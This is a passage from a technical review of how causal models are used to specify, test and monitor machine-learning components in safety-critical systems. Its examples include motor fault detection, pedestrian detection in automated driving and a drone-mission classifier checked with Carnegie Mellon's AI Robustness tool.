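A graph can also show a developer what data to collect. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) uses a causal model of reduced road friction to work out what real and simulated data must contain.

*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller example, a Siemens system for detecting cooling faults in electric motors. In three workshops, two Siemens engineers and two academic researchers turned five pieces of engineering knowledge into a graph. A broken fan blade makes the motor vibrate and can also reduce the airflow that cools it. Vibration therefore predicts cooling faults, but a motor can vibrate while its cooling works normally.

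The causal graph yielded several requirements. The training data must include cases where a mechanical fault causes vibration without a cooling fault, and the classifier must not rely on vibration alone. The data must also cover different outside temperatures, because these affect the temperature sensor on the motor's surface.

The graph implies that vibration and outside temperature are independent, so a monitor could raise an alarm if they became correlated. A correlation would suggest that conditions no longer match the graph, for example because cold weather has started to break fans.

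Heyn and colleagues also suggest triggering faults at different outside temperatures and checking that the detection rate stays the same. This test is useful, but the independence condition they cite doesn't imply that the rate will stay the same. The condition is only that outside temperature makes no difference once the sensor readings are known, and one of those readings depends on outside temperature.

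The paper, which describes itself as a vision, shows that engineers can turn their knowledge into specific requirements. It does not show that these requirements make a classifier more robust than conventional ones would. It also leaves open how to tell whether a graph has enough variables and how to choose between competing graphs.

### From causes of failure to runtime risk

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses "causal model" in a looser sense, for the chain of events that leads to a failure. For example, gaps in the training data leave a weakness in a pedestrian detector. An unusual input exposes the weakness and produces an error, later checks miss the error, and the car does something unsafe. Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories:

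1. Direct measurements of the whole system's failure rate.
2. Tests of the model's weaknesses, such as how its errors are distributed and how it responds to small changes in the input.
3. Measures during operation, such as comparing the camera's output with radar, and the share of errors they catch.
4. Measures during design, such as better training data or a narrower operating domain.

Combining these categories can reduce what testing has to demonstrate directly. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a radar check catches 90% of the misses, the system misses one in 10,000. But the developer has to measure that 90% in the conditions that cause the detector's misses, because heavy rain might affect both sensors.

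Burton applies the scheme to pedestrian detection, tracing some false alarms to spurious correlations in the training data and others to distribution shift. The analysis is illustrative, with no measured results. Burton accepts that inferring the actual failure rate from the evidence involves a "leap of faith", which the developer should make as small as possible. The scheme helps organise an argument, but it has no equations for calculating what happens when conditions change.

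A group at the University of York has proposed adding causal models to safety cases. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses the sources of uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous systems and suggests that a combination of extensions to conventional methods could reduce this uncertainty. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a structural causal model of the environment and the system's own state. The model combines fixed limits, probabilities and causal links in a form that software can check.

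In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains why an ordinary predictive model isn't enough for a safety case. The model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case requires knowing how the risk changes when visibility gets worse. The association can differ from this effect if, for example, drivers mostly go out in fog when they are in a hurry.

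The York group illustrates its method by analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements for autonomous driving. It also proposes using the model as a basis for checking probabilistic guarantees and monitoring cars on the road, but the driving examples don't show that these uses work.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) comes closer to a working monitor for a self-parking car. It starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its causes back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. It then turns the resulting fault tree into a Bayesian network, a graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents. Experts supply most of the initial tables. While the car is driving, the network uses current conditions to update a confidence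 estimate for the detector.

They built a prototype that covers both the design stage and the updating. This shows that such a monitor can run, but not that its confidence scores match how often the detector fails. Some of its ingredients also need work:

- Where a failure needs two events, the method multiplies their probabilities. As the rain example showed, this underestimates the risk if the events share a cause that the network leaves out.
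- It measures how well a dataset covers the relevant scenarios by the share of samples that contain one. A dataset with 10,000 copies of one relevant scene would get a perfect score.
- Its example of learning the operating domain's limits from simulations contains a strange result. For a fast car in heavy rain, the rules allow driving when visibility is below about 2.6 km and forbid it when visibility is better.

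An engineer with a causal graph would immediately reject that last rule, so the mistake in this example is also an argument for using causal knowledge.

### Carnegie Mellon's AI Robustness tool

The AI Robustness tool tests whether a finished classifier agrees with a causal estimate. It was developed by the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense. *Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) demonstrates the tool on drones that photograph places of interest. The drones can take off from a base called Home or one called Away, and a classifier predicts whether a mission will get its images. The classifier suggests that the choice of base has little effect, which the planners suspect is wrong.

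To discover a causal graph, the user gives the tool the classifier's training data and a file that ranks the variables by what can affect what. In the drone example, mission urgency comes first, then the sensitivity of the region, the base, distances, weather and so on, with the images last. The ranking rules out absurd arrows, such as one from ice on the drone to the air temperature. The tool then searches for a graph that fits both the data and the ranking.

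One step is to choose an adjustment set. Holding the variables in this set fixed removes the confounding between base and success, if the graph is right. The tool finds two such sets, one containing the region's sensitivity and the other the mission's urgency.

**Estimate the effect.** For each set, the tool estimates how much the choice of base changes the chance of success, with a confidence interval.

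The user calculates the effect that the classifier's predictions imply and compares it with the two intervals. If the effect lies inside both, the tool reports that the classifier is working as intended. If it lies inside only one, the classifier is probably fine, but the user should check some of the data. If it lies outside both, the tool reports significant bias.

In the drone case, the implied effect was outside both intervals. Testa advises planners to be wary of the classifier's predictions for this purpose, and developers to concentrate on region sensitivity and urgency when they retrain it.

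Here is a hypothetical example of how the classifier could have gone wrong. Suppose half of all missions are urgent, and 80% of urgent missions start from Home, compared with 20% of routine ones.

| | Success from Home | Success from Away |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent missions | 60% | 40% |
| Routine missions | 90% | 70% |
| All missions | 66% | 64% |

Home improves the chance of success by 20 percentage points for both kinds of mission. The bases seem almost equally good overall only because Home handles most of the difficult missions, which lowers its average. If the tool's interval for the effect ran from 15 to 25 points, a classifier that implied an effect of 2 points would fail.

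Even an accurate classifier could fail the last step. A classifier that had learned all four success rates perfectly would still give average predictions of 66% for Home and 64% for Away. The user should instead switch the base for each mission, keep the mission's urgency the same, and see how the prediction changes. If the classifier also uses the distance to the target, which depends on the base, switching the base without updating the distance would miss part of the base's effect.

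The intervals allow for sampling error but not for a wrong graph. Comparing the estimates from the two adjustment sets is a partial check, since they should agree if the graph is right. They could still agree on the wrong answer if an unrecorded variable, such as the skill of the crews at each base, affects both estimates. A correct estimate of one effect also gives little information about the rest of the classifier's behaviour.

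The tool is free and open source. In September 2025, Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust* said the institute was still looking for Defense Department partners to try it and give feedback. The drone case demonstrates the procedure well, but it doesn't show how often the tool's verdicts are right.

### Should every learned relation have a causal basis?

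The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets a more ambitious goal for developers of safety-critical systems, which is to "guarantee that all learned statistical relationships have a causal basis". It presents this as part of a research agenda, not a certification rule, and calls for practical ways to prevent or at least detect non-causal learning. It also acknowledges that existing methods often need data from controlled interventions, which may be hard to obtain when safety is at stake.

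A causal basis doesn't make a relation safe to use, although the goal is reasonable as a warning against shortcuts. In the two-feature example, the disease causes the symptom, but a model that relies on the symptom does badly when a treatment reverses the link. Tobacco stains don't cause lung disease, but they can improve predictions when nobody has recorded smoking. It would be more useful to require that each relation the system depends on will hold under the changes named in the safety case, or that someone will notice if it doesn't.

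Critics object that nobody can verify the graph behind such a claim. Different graphs can fit the same observational data, and discovery methods still get many arrows wrong. Engineers also have little experience using causal graphs in autonomous systems. In *Extending Structural Causal Models for Use in Autonomous Embodied Systems*, Howard and Kunze (2024) expect causal models to make these systems more transparent, but say that this use of causality is still at an early stage.

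Omitted variables are an even bigger problem, because the calculation can look precise while leaving out the main danger. In the rain example, suppose one dry emergency in 200 happens on a freezing night, when darkness always delays detection and ice always lengthens the stop. Dry weather could still have 1% late detections and 1% long stops, as in the table, but they would occur together in about 0.5% of dry emergencies instead of 0.01%. The overall risk would be more than eight times the original estimate. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better-calibrated probabilities can't reveal a hazard the model cannot represent.

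Defenders can reply that the graph helps to expose this mistake. According to the graph, late detections and long stops are independent in dry weather, so 1,000 staged emergencies should produce about 0.1 double failures. If freezing nights were as common in the tests as on the road, the developer would see about five, but a developer who tested only in summer would not see this discrepancy.

Another objection is the amount of expert judgment a causal model needs. The parking study divides vehicle lighting into two levels, outside light into five, rain into three, fog into five, snow into three and speed into three. A full table of how these affect detection would need 1,350 rows, and experts can't give reliable figures for that many combinations. Grouping the conditions makes the table smaller, but each grouping adds an assumption that somebody has to defend.

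Christensen and colleagues offer an easier alternative that needs no causal graph. They treat each recorded set of conditions as a point and score new conditions by their closeness to all the points. If α₁, α₂ and so on measure closeness to each point, the total score is 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…, and the system is inside its operating domain if this score exceeds a threshold. For example, two points with closeness 0.5 and 0.4 give a score of 0.7. The method can capture complicated combinations of weather and speed that experts would struggle to write down. They tested it on synthetic data and an aviation case.

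This method detects unfamiliar conditions well, but conditions that look familiar can still be dangerous. If a new coating makes the road slippery, the recorded weather and speed will look the same as before. The method would also reject a harmless combination of conditions simply because it was new, while a causal model might give a reason to allow it.

The best reply to these objections is that a safety case without a graph also makes assumptions about what will stay the same, usually without stating them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes basing safety guarantees on an explicit model of the environment, partly because this reveals the designers' assumptions, but warns that these may hold only some of the time. It suggests checking that models with learned causal structure give enough weight to models from the scientific literature. A developer who doubts a particular link can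 also calculate the worst case without assuming it. Ma and colleagues propose making safety conclusions conditional on assumptions that the system checks as it runs, so that it slows down, waits or gathers more information when the evidence is insufficient.

These replies justify using causal models to find hazards, choose tests and design monitors, but they don't yet justify replacing test distance with a causal calculation. A developer who adds a test because of a wrong graph wastes some money, but people may get hurt if the developer skips a test for the same reason. A regulator should therefore ask for much stronger evidence before accepting a graph as a reason to test less.

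### What would settle the matter

Researchers could give two teams the same system, budget and time. One would build its safety case with a causal model, and the other with conventional hazard analysis, near-collision statistics and a monitor for unfamiliar conditions. Both teams would predict the failure rate under a list of changes, such as a wetter city, a dirty camera or a new type of tyre. The researchers would then make those changes on a test track, along with some that neither team had expected.

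The comparison should count missed hazards and false alarms as well as errors in the predicted rates, because a monitor that stops the car too often is not useful either. The comparison would need several teams and systems to separate the value of the method from the skill of the people using it. If the teams using causal graphs predicted failures better only for changes already in their graphs, that would support using graphs to plan tests but not to rule out hazards.

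The AI Robustness tool needs a simpler trial. Operators could measure the true effect of the base by assigning drones to bases at random, then check whether that effect falls inside the interval the tool had calculated from earlier, non-random missions. If the tool's 95% intervals are accurate, they should contain the true effect in about 47 or 48 out of 50 such trials. If they contained it in only 40, users would know that the intervals were too narrow, probably because the graphs used to calculate them were often wrong.
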